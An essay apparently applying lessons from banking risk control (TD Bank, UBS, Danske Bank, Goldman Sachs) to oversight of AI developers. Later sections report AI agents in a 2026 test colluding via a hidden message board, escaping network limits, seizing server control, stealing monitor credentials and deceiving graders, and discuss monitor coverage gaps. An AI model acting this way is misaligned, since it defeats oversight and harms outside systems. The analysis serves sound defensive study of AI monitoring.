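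*Why Risk Managers?* (Kishore, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for a bank to employ separate checkers instead of paying risk-takers to be careful. To make an employee work hard on an investment, the bank has to offer a large reward for success, but that reward also tempts the employee to gamble. The bank can keep the reward if a risk manager vetoes the gambles, as long as it doesn't offer the risk manager the same reward.

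The pay rule is hardest to apply to the chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees the whole bank. A bonus based on the bank's total profit would depend on the business she oversees. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted the CRO's pay to reflect the need for independence, but it did not propose a formula.

In conclusion 131 of its report, the Commission approved of banks that let control staff help assess senior and front-line employees, and it saw a strong case for going further. It warned that front-line staff threaten the second line's independence when they help assess it, especially if they already have higher status. A risk officer on a flat salary still has a large *B* if the head of lending writes part of his annual review. But lenders know things about him that nobody else does, such as whether he answers questions promptly and understands their market. A bank could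 collect that information as evidence and leave the rating to his own managers.

### Risk managers' relative pay and mortgage defaults

Before the crisis, many American lenders made mortgages to sell to investors. The investors bore most of the later losses, so the lenders had little reason to check borrowers carefully. In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) examined what made lenders more careful. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives, as Ellul and Yerramilli explain in the 2010 version of their own study. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when this share was larger.

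Keys and colleagues describe a strong risk department as a partial remedy. Requiring mortgage brokers to keep some of their own money at stake also helped. The result for risk managers is a correlation, and cautious directors could explain it here too. It is also unclear how higher pay would help. It might attract abler risk managers or give them more to lose, but it might also just reflect how much the other executives listened to them.

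Most banks paid the chief risk officer (CRO) far less than the chief executive. Kashyap, citing Ellul and Yerramilli's early data, reports that in the middle half of the banks, the CRO earned an estimated 19% to 32% of the chief executive's pay between 2003 and 2006. Shares in banks with relatively well-paid CROs were less volatile in 2007 and 2008, but Ellul and Yerramilli's longer comparison found no link between CROs' relative pay and tail risk. The evidence gives some support to paying CROs like senior executives, but doesn't show how much the higher pay helps.

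### Bad news before a rotation

Careers can matter as much as pay. Kashyap noted in 2010 that nobody had properly documented the career paths of senior risk managers. The evidence is better for loan officers who had to report on their own borrowers. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each company had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and gave the company a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5.

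An officer who downgraded a company was also admitting that her own client was in trouble. The bank's policy recommended moving each company to a new officer after three years, so she knew roughly when a colleague would take over and see the file. These figures come from a 2008 version of the study by Hertzberg and colleagues. They compared the officers' ratings with those other banks gave the same companies at the same time, so they could separate changes in the officers' reporting from changes in the companies.

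During the first two years, officers' ratings grew more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when rotation was near, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default, so the officers had evidently known more than they were reporting.

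The change also appeared where the same officer kept the company after three years, so the expectation of a successor caused it, not a successor's arrival. A second set of ratings, computer-generated from repayment records and accounts, showed no such pattern, so the companies themselves probably had not changed.

The officers' later careers explain their behaviour. The bank didn't share salary data, so Hertzberg and colleagues counted the companies each officer managed. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. If her successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no penalty. In the inequality, a coming rotation raised *d*, the chance of being found out, and a newly arrived officer had a *B* close to zero. The oldest quarter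 of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their reporting.

These officers were in the first line, but a second-line officer who has approved the same trading desk for three years is in a similar position. After a rotation, the new reviewer has little to lose at first by reporting a problem, but also knows less. *Costs of Job Rotation*, which also uses data on individual loans, points to another difficulty. If the information about a borrower is mostly a matter of judgement, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both may make less effort. Rotation should therefore work best when the outgoing reviewer leaves a written assessment that can be checked against later events.

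### TD Bank's flat budget

A bank can also weaken its checkers by limiting their budgets. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. The fullest account of its spending is in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), which sets out the criminal charge against the bank.

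American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. At a large bank, software checks transactions against rules, known as scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction matches one. Analysts then decide whether to investigate or report the transaction. TD had such a system, a qualified officer in charge of it in the United States, and written policies. The US Department of Justice accepts that parts of the programme looked adequate on paper.

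Senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget, including the one for preventing money laundering, was supposed to grow from year to year. If transactions increase by 8% a year, a flat budget pays for half as much checking per transaction after nine years, even without inflation.

TD did not substantially update its monitoring software between 2014 and 2022, although its business grew and became riskier. The software did not check any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles many American payroll and bill payments, and it left out most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, it failed to check about $18.3 trillion of activity. The unchecked transactions made up 92% of the bank's total by number and 74% by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*.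 TD had left out whole categories of payments, though many of the unchecked payments carried little risk and no bank examines every payment equally closely.

This could happen without anyone overruling an analyst. If the software has no scenario for a type of payment, it raises no alert for a manager to dismiss. New scenarios cost money to write, and they produce more alerts, which need more analysts. TD's analysts could do honest work on every alert they received and still miss most of the transactions that passed through the bank, whereas Credit Suisse's risk staff at least had a weekly record of the limits Archegos had broken.

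TD's second line enforced the spending cap on itself. The officer responsible for the American programme was supposed to set its budget and manage its staffing, but needed approval from the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer for the annual budget and every hire. The chief officer also ran the technology team, so the American officer regarded software problems as somebody else's responsibility.

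In 2013 TD Bank paid $37.5 million to settle an earlier case, and the director of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, criticised its "poorly resourced and trained staff". Over the next decade, regulators, consultants and the bank's own internal auditors repeatedly identified problems with its monitoring. Senior executives and directors knew of some of these problems. According to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*, the agency found that the bank consistently chose the least costly response, even if it left the problem unsolved.

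Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze ran the largest and laundered over $470 million, much of it in cash that he carried into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. Employees could see him at the counter, and he bribed some of them with gift cards, so a bigger software budget alone would not have stopped him. Five employees also helped another network send about $39 million to Colombia. The spending cap still contributed to these failures, since the bank trained its branch staff poorly and had few other ways to catch what they missed.

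TD agreed to pay about $3.09 billion to four authorities and accepted five years of probation, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). The settlement also capped its American assets and limited its expansion (White & Case, *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea*). FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion of the total, its largest penalty against a bank, and appointed an independent monitor for four years. The bank must search its old transactions for suspicious activity it should have reported, and an independent review must examine which employees took part in the failures or did not escalate them. The monitor stays until about October 2028 and the probation lasts until October 2029, so both are about half complete at the end of 2026.

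The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency requires the boards of TD's American banks to certify that they have given the repair work enough money and staff before the banks pay dividends to their parent. Executives who cut spending on controls therefore put those dividends at risk, which gives people outside the control function a reason to protect its budget.

### Shares held by AI safety staff

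AI developers commonly pay staff, including safety staff, partly in shares or similar rights. A bank with many divisions can make a risk officer's pay independent of the division she checks, as the Financial Stability Forum's rule requires. But when an AI company's value depends on one family of models, its safety staff oversee the whole business, so paying them in shares conflicts with that rule.

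Shares can still give checkers a reason to prevent disasters. An employee who can't sell for several years loses money if a dangerous release ruins the company, much as a banker does under a deferred bonus. But the strength of this incentive depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose delaying a release would lower the share price by 1%, while a disaster would halve it. An employee thinking only of his shares would then favour delay only if the release had more than a 2% chance of causing the disaster. He would approve a release with a 1% chance, which would alarm almost everyone else. His loss is also limited to the value of his shares, however much harm the model does to people outside the company.

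Shares can also give a company power over people who leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it should never have been in the documents. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise. Even if the company never meant to use the clause, an employee deciding whether to object in public would have had to count the equity as part of *B*.

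A developer could pay the people who approve releases as much as their colleagues' equity is worth, but in cash or a fund of other companies' shares. Paying them less would repeat the mistake the Forum warned about. Matching the equity would be expensive if the company did well, and some good candidates would probably turn down the job, so it makes most sense for the few people whose signature a release needs. Early employees who already hold large stakes are a harder case, and the company might have to help them sell.

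### Moving between safety and product teams

Safety researchers and product engineers share many skills, and companies move people between safety and other work, as OpenAI did with Aleksander Mądry. These moves spread knowledge of the models, and a former product engineer may know their weak points. But a tester who hopes to join the product team next year has a reason not to annoy its manager. The Parliamentary Commission's warning about appraisals also applies, because a company that asks colleagues on other teams to rate its testers may be asking people whose launches the testers delayed.

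Rival employers offer some protection to staff who object. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and criticised the company's priorities, he joined Anthropic within weeks. A researcher who can change jobs that easily risks little by objecting. Employees who are less well known, or whose skills are mostly in the company's internal procedures, have more to lose.

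The Argentine study suggests rotating reviewers between models. Someone who judged one version safe has a stake in that judgement when testing the next, so a newcomer can report a missed danger with less embarrassment. But much of the evidence about a model is open to interpretation, and *Costs of Job Rotation* gives a reason to expect rotation to work less well there. The outgoing reviewer should at least record specific predictions, such as which tasks the next version will fail, so that the company can later tell whose judgement was wrong.

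### Promised and delivered computing power

A safety team at an AI company needs computing power as much as salaries, because it has to run and train models to study them. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

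The promise had the same weakness as TD's flat budget, because it tied the amount to 2023 levels. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's amount is about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI may not have delivered even that. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the leadership had repeatedly refused its requests.

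Altman publicly replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research. That August, Kokotajlo, a former employee, told *Fortune* that the number of staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. These figures are his estimates, and they depend on whose work counts as safety. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

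The case differs from TD's because Leike's team did long-term research and was not responsible for checking whether a model could be released. A shortage of computing power would have slowed the team's discoveries but not necessarily let a dangerous model through. The closer parallel with TD is the automated monitoring of models in use. A company under pressure to save money could cut back that monitoring, without dismissing anyone or changing a threshold, by letting the monitor read a smaller share of the models' actions as use grows.

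A developer can guard against this by budgeting for a set level of coverage instead of a set amount of spending. The safety team would state what share of actions the monitor must read, with a higher share for dangerous work, and how quickly someone must review an alarm. The company would then have to fund that standard or ask the board to approve a lower one. A report to the board is not enough by itself, since TD's directors received regular briefings on the bank's programme. The useful figure for them would have been the share of transactions that the software was checking, which was 8%.

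## What the checkers can see

TD Bank's analysts could do nothing about the 92% of transactions that their software never checked. Similarly, a risk officer with a secure job, a veto and a good salary can't stop dangerous activity he never sees. This mattered a great deal at the start of the financial crisis in 2007, when several large firms held similar mortgage investments but some understood much sooner than others what they owned.

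### Eleven firms in a falling market

The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of seven regulators from five countries, sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. Its report, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), compares the firms that had coped well by the end of 2007 with those that had lost heavily.

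At the firms that coped well, executives, business managers and control staff told one another what they knew. Some spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge their holdings while that was still cheap. At some of the firms that coped less well, layers of management delayed or distorted bad news on its way up, and business units kept information to themselves. One unit might know that mortgage lenders were becoming careless while another kept buying their loans.

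The more successful firms also valued their investments themselves. They distrusted the credit rating agencies and hired their own experts, and once the trouble began they sometimes sold a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. Firms with larger losses kept valuing top-rated mortgage securities at or near face value while the mortgages behind them were going bad.

Nobody cited independence as a problem at any of the eleven firms, but risk staff at the firms in greater difficulty had less contact with business managers than those at the more successful firms. A checker who never talks to the traders may be independent and still know very little. HBOS had the opposite problem because its divisional risk staff sat so close to the business that they adopted its targets. The more successful firms seem to have avoided both problems by giving risk managers their own authority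 and having them talk to the business all the time.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The regulators judged a small number of firms after the results were known, and they called their findings interim because the crisis was not over. Managers who have just avoided a disaster are also likely to remember their meetings as useful.

### Ten days of losses at Goldman Sachs

In late 2006 the investment bank Goldman Sachs stood to lose money if American mortgages fell in value. According to *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Goldman revalued almost everything it held at market prices every day, and Viniar, its chief financial officer, read the resulting profit and loss figures himself. That December the mortgage business began to lose money day after day.

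After ten losing days in a row, Viniar called a meeting, which Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months* dates to 14 December. The mortgage traders and their managers went through the positions with staff from the independent control and risk groups. They could not agree on where the market was heading, but they decided to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce Goldman's exposure.

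The bank's main risk measure gave little reason for such a meeting. The mortgage department's value-at-risk was only about $12 million to $13 million a day, according to *Interview of Craig Broderick* (Hinkley, 2010), a memo by an investigator for the US crisis inquiry on his conversation with Goldman's chief risk officer. Goldman also had the daily losses, which it could trust because nearly 5,000 controllers, who reported separately from the traders, were responsible for the valuations. At JPMorgan in 2012, the traders chose prices that hid much of their losses, so an executive who read the daily figures there would have learned far less.

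Broderick also told Hinkley that traders at some other firms knew their derivatives carried extra risk, but could ignore it because their controllers and risk managers did not know about it.

Both accounts come from Goldman executives defending their firm, and its record was mixed. It still held a lot of risky corporate loans at the end of 2007. It also reduced its mortgage risk partly by selling to clients, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations titled one of its exhibits on the bank "Profiting at the Expense of Clients". Viniar replied that the buyers had their own view of what the investments were worth. Good information helped Goldman protect itself but gave it no reason to protect anyone else.

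### How $50 billion dropped out of UBS's reports

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on mortgage-related investments in 2007 and the first half of 2008. It published a report to shareholders on the causes in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, then confirmed those causes in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) and found that the bank had not understood the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

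UBS's largest single source of loss was a type of security that looked almost free of risk. The bank bundled mortgage securities and divided each bundle into layers, with the lower layers taking the first losses. It sold many of the lower layers and kept the top ones, which paid little interest and had the highest credit rating, AAA. By the summer of 2007 it held about $50 billion of these top layers.

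Senior managers could not see this holding for two reasons. The bank's models treated the top layers as adding nothing to value-at-risk, so key risk reports left them out. Managers also received only net figures, which excluded any position the bank regarded as hedged. Some of those hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If the bank held $1 billion of these securities with a hedge that paid the first 3%, or $30 million, the net report would show no exposure, but the bank would still lose $170 million if the securities fell 20% in value.

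UBS had warnings from its own staff. Its research analysts published a good deal of evidence that the mortgage market was deteriorating, and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". The analysts did not expect losses in the AAA layers, but the risk managers made no use of the warnings the analysts did give. Internal audit told a risk committee that such layers could lose value suddenly. The committee asked for a thorough analysis of the bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

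The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. They would have found it hard to challenge a trader about a position that the report showed as zero. But someone could have asked what the report left out, and UBS's own account criticised its market risk team for failing to "challenge" the desk enough, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). A crude list of everything the bank held, at face value and before hedges, would have shown the $50 billion.

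### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a Finnish bank in 2007 and its Estonian business with it. That business served thousands of customers from outside Estonia, many with links to Russia and other former Soviet countries. By the end of 2015, about €200 billion had passed through their accounts. Danske could not say exactly how much of this was suspicious, but it expected that a large part was.

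The main account is *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that the bank hired. The firm examined about 10,000 customers in the branch's portfolio of foreign customers and another 5,000 outside it, according to JD Supra's *Danske Bank CEO Resigns*.

Head office in Copenhagen could see very little of this business. The branch ran its own computer system, so the group's monitoring of customers and payments did not cover it. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's system but dropped the plan as too expensive. Many of the customer files were in Estonian or Russian, which few people in Copenhagen could read. Head office relied on the branch's own control staff, who were not independent enough of the local managers. From the end of 2012 until November 2013, the bank also had no officer responsible for preventing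 money laundering, although Danish law required one.

The bank's head office in Copenhagen therefore passed on assurances it could not check. According to the Danish financial regulator, when it asked the bank's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor about Estonia in 2007, both replied that there were no money-laundering problems there. The Estonian regulator had found deficiencies in an inspection that year. The two executives may well have believed what they said.

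Some clues reached head office without anyone having to read a file. In 2012, 8% of the branch's customers were Russian, and they produced 35% of its profit. In July 2013, one of the two banks that handled the branch's dollar payments stopped because of concerns about the branch's foreign customers. Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia* records that the Estonian regulator informed the Danish authorities of its findings in five separate years between 2007 and 2014.

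In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, sent head office the warning that finally had an effect. He emailed about a British partnership that was moving large sums through the bank's Estonian branch. He had looked it up in the UK's public company register and found that it had filed accounts describing itself as dormant. Danske's internal auditors visited the branch and largely confirmed his concerns early in 2014.

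Danske then took about two more years to close the portfolio. Poor visibility helps explain the bank's inaction up to 2013, but not the delay after that. Danske now says on its website that many of these people "should never have been customers".

### Coverage and accuracy

Credit Suisse's risk staff saw Archegos break its limits every week and made the wrong decision about it. Better analysts or a stronger veto might have helped there, but they would not have helped Danske's central monitoring team in Copenhagen, which never received the Estonian payment data.

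The same distinction applies to a monitor that reads the actions of an AI model:

*share of harmful actions caught* = *share of actions the monitor reads* × *share of harmful ones it recognises*

Suppose a monitor recognises 95% of the harmful actions it reads, but reads only 60% of all actions. It catches 57% of the harmful ones. Improving the monitor until it recognises 99% would raise that figure to 59%, while having the original monitor read 80% of actions would raise it to 76%. The 95% may also be too optimistic if the monitor comes from the same family as the model and shares its blind spots.

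The formula assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly, but they probably are not. People with money to hide had good reason to prefer a branch where staff asked few questions. An AI model can end up in an unwatched place without seeking it out, because a company may put its least tested models there. Early research versions have had the least safety work, and nobody outside the company uses them.

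A gap in coverage also does not appear in the monitor's own results. A developer who tests the monitor only on records it already reads will still measure 95%. To find the gap, the developer needs a second count of activity from a source the monitored team does not control, such as the computing bill. If the bill shows 100,000 hours of model use in a month and the monitor's records account for 60,000, someone should have to explain the other 40,000. Danske's head office could have used the branch's profits as a similar check.

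### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI was unusually frank about what it was watching during the break-in and who noticed what.

The test measured how well the agents could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents, not on research work such as training and testing. Ordinary security software monitored the research network.

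Staff saw several signs of trouble before the break-in:

- In May, agents working on separate tasks began to leave one another messages on a shared server. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and found agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the cyberattack test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
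- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, replaced it and closed the weaknesses they had found. Cyberattack tests resumed on 7 July.

At that point the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

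OpenAI had both problems that banks had in 2007. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the tests, much as Danske lacked data from Estonia. People saw the message board twice, but the news did not reach the leaders who needed it, as happened at the weaker firms in the regulators' survey. Wider monitoring would have fixed only the first problem.

Monitors that read the reasoning would still have helped. Responders could tell from the June alarm that agents were probing the network, but not what the agents were trying to do. When OpenAI later read the agents' reasoning, it found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. Koch and his co-authors criticise the company for not monitoring the reasoning even after it had caught the agents breaking out and working together. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI had clear evidence of a serious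 compromise on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, and a monitor usually does well on the incident that prompted it. Somebody also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

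According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. It therefore did not cover the sightings in May and June.

### Models inside the company

Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have said that their models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic said its models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

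At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. He also doubted whether the safety tests that companies publish represent the conditions in which the models run. This was a general warning, not a survey of companies, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements support it.

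OpenAI's report shows how much oversight of the same company's models could vary with their use before the incident:

| Use of the model | Oversight before the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Customers' use of products | Software that blocks dangerous cyberattack requests, and an optional second model that reviews a coding agent's riskier actions |
| Employees' coding agents | Monitors that read the agent's reasoning, the main focus of this work |
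| Training runs | Network security tools, with less attention to reasoning |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Network security tools, with the product safeguards deliberately off |

Companies have good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test, because a company that wants to know whether a model can break into a computer learns little if a filter refuses every attempt. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only records and raises alarms leaves the test score unchanged. The monitor does use computing power, and it may produce many alarms when the assigned task is to attack software, so the company would have to set it to look for actions outside that task.

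OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including in training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses what happened in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond.

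Exceptions can weaken even a monitoring rule that covers everything. A research team with a deadline will sometimes have a sensible reason to run a model without the monitor, perhaps because it slows the experiment or crashes. If the team can switch it off without outside approval, coverage will gradually shrink, even if each decision is reasonable. Each exception therefore needs the same outside approval and end date as an exception to a bank's risk limit. The company should also keep a list of all the gaps so the board can see which activity goes unmonitored.

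The records need similar protection. At Danske the branch held the files and decided in practice what Copenhagen learned from them. An AI company can send a copy of each action to storage that neither the research team nor the model can alter. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. A monitor is less independent if the model it watches can get its credentials. On 19 July, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised its alarm more than two hours earlier, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have kept working if agents had used those credentials against it.

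Full records are also of limited use if nobody can interpret them. According to Gioino, Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". The reasoning itself may also become less informative. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra, a model it has since released, as harder to monitor. A company could then log every action of every model and understand less of what it logged. It should therefore regularly plant known harmful actions among the real ones and count how many its reviewers find.

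## Outside checks: auditors, supervisors and staff who report wrongdoing

If a bank's risk and compliance staff overlook a danger, or see it and lose the argument, other people may still catch it. Internal auditors check those staff members' work, government examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and ordinary employees can report what they have seen. Some countries also hold executives personally responsible for failures in their area, but all of these checks have failed at large banks.

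### Wells Fargo's auditors

Internal auditors at Wells Fargo reviewed the branch business during the years when its employees were opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. The bank's independent directors found in 2017 that the auditors had generally rated the controls on sales abuse as effective but hadn't tried to find out why employees were cheating. Such an audit can be accurate about the controls it tests and still miss the cause of the abuse. If a bank investigates every suspicious account as its procedure requires, the procedure passes the audit, even if sales goals are leading employees to open new suspicious accounts every day.

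In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) brought charges against three people whose job was to check the branches. Claudia Russ Anderson was the risk officer who had reported to the head of the branch business. David Julian was the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko had led the audits of the branches. The OCC accused Russ Anderson of failing to challenge the sales practices and of misleading its examiners. It accused the auditors of failing to plan work that would uncover the misconduct and failing to escalate it.

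All three contested the charges. In January 2025 the OCC banned Russ Anderson from banking and fined her $10 million. It fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. They could challenge these orders in a federal appeals court.

Regulators seldom punish checkers this heavily, and the case gives other auditors a reason to object, because they can now lose more than a bonus by staying silent. But the decision came more than eight years after the scandal became public, and a penalty that slow may do little to deter an auditor who expects to retire in five years.

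### Examiners who deferred to the banks

Bank examiners don't depend on the banks they examine for their pay or promotion, and they can demand almost any record. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had done so little to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and answered in *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*.

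Beim found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks and to their own superiors. Examiners relied on a bank's staff for information, which gave the examiners a reason to stay on good terms with them. Examiners also worked by consensus, which tended to soften their findings, and people who had lost a few arguments stopped raising objections. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

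Beim recommended hiring more independent-minded people, even if some proved disruptive. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and says the Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused to change that finding. The Fed denied this. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. One reason was that the law protected only staff who reported a breach of a law or regulation, and the Fed guidance she relied on was neither.

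Beim's evidence comes from interviews after a disaster, when people had reasons to blame the institution. But the supervisors of HBOS and Danske Bank also accepted the banks' assurances when they should have tested them. Independent pay and legal access evidently don't prevent capture if the examiner needs the bank's cooperation every day and has managers who dislike conflict.

### Personal responsibility for senior managers

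After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish the executives of failed banks, because nobody could show who had been responsible for what. The Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was responsible for that area and fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

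The original law would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps. Parliament removed that requirement before regulators could use it, so regulators now have to prove that a manager failed to take them. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can also be charged with a separate criminal offence, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years.

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. That figure calls for some caution because firms were answering their own regulator. The regime also applied to all banks on the same day, so researchers cannot compare them with similar banks outside it.

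Regulators have fined few people under the regime. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, which locked customers out of their accounts. The regime's main benefit may be that executives who have signed a statement of responsibilities ask harder questions before something goes wrong, though they may also spend more time collecting documents to prove that they asked. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden.

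### Protecting bank whistleblowers

Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager fined under the regime. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising someone it had recently hired, whom Staley knew from an earlier job. He used the bank's security staff to try to find out who had written one of them. The regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, and he kept his job for another three years.

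Large British banks must now appoint a non-executive director to protect the whistleblowing channel and tell staff that they can go straight to the regulators. Direct access to the regulators matters because a report made inside the company can reach the person it accuses. Paul Moore was in charge of HBOS's whistleblowing channel when the bank removed him.

Employees uncover fraud that auditors and regulators miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

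Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, a whistleblower can receive a share of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Since 2010 the SEC has offered similar rewards, of 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million.

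These laws can leave people exposed to retaliation. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 2010 law's protection from retaliation covers only employees who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells her manager first, as most companies ask, and is fired before she reports to the SEC has to rely on older, weaker protections.

### How an AI company could set up internal audit

When Schuett wrote in 2022, AI laboratories usually had no internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how to build one. It notes that AI companies already pay for outside tests of particular dangers and for security certification, but it found little evidence that anyone was checking whether the whole organisation followed its own safety rules.

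Their first design choice is what to audit. They describe three levels:

| Level | What the auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, records, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, how staff escalate problems, what the board sees | Slowly | Low |

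Each level of audit misses some risks. Testing the model doesn't show whether a thief could copy it. Checking the surrounding systems may show that staff would notice a successful attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. A company can pass a governance audit and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had written security policies in 2017, but hackers exploited a known weakness that it had left unrepaired.

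An audit of the surrounding systems would have been the most useful kind at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, because it could have found the monitoring gap before the Hugging Face break-in.

The company also has to choose between employing its auditors and hiring an outside firm. Staff auditors know the company and can read confidential material without it leaving the building, but outsiders may not trust them. They may also come from the safety teams they audit, so the company needs a waiting period before they review their old work. An outside firm can start quickly and has more auditing experience, but it knows the technology less well and may want to sell the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer that the company employ a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Only the executive's own team would then need access to the most sensitive material.

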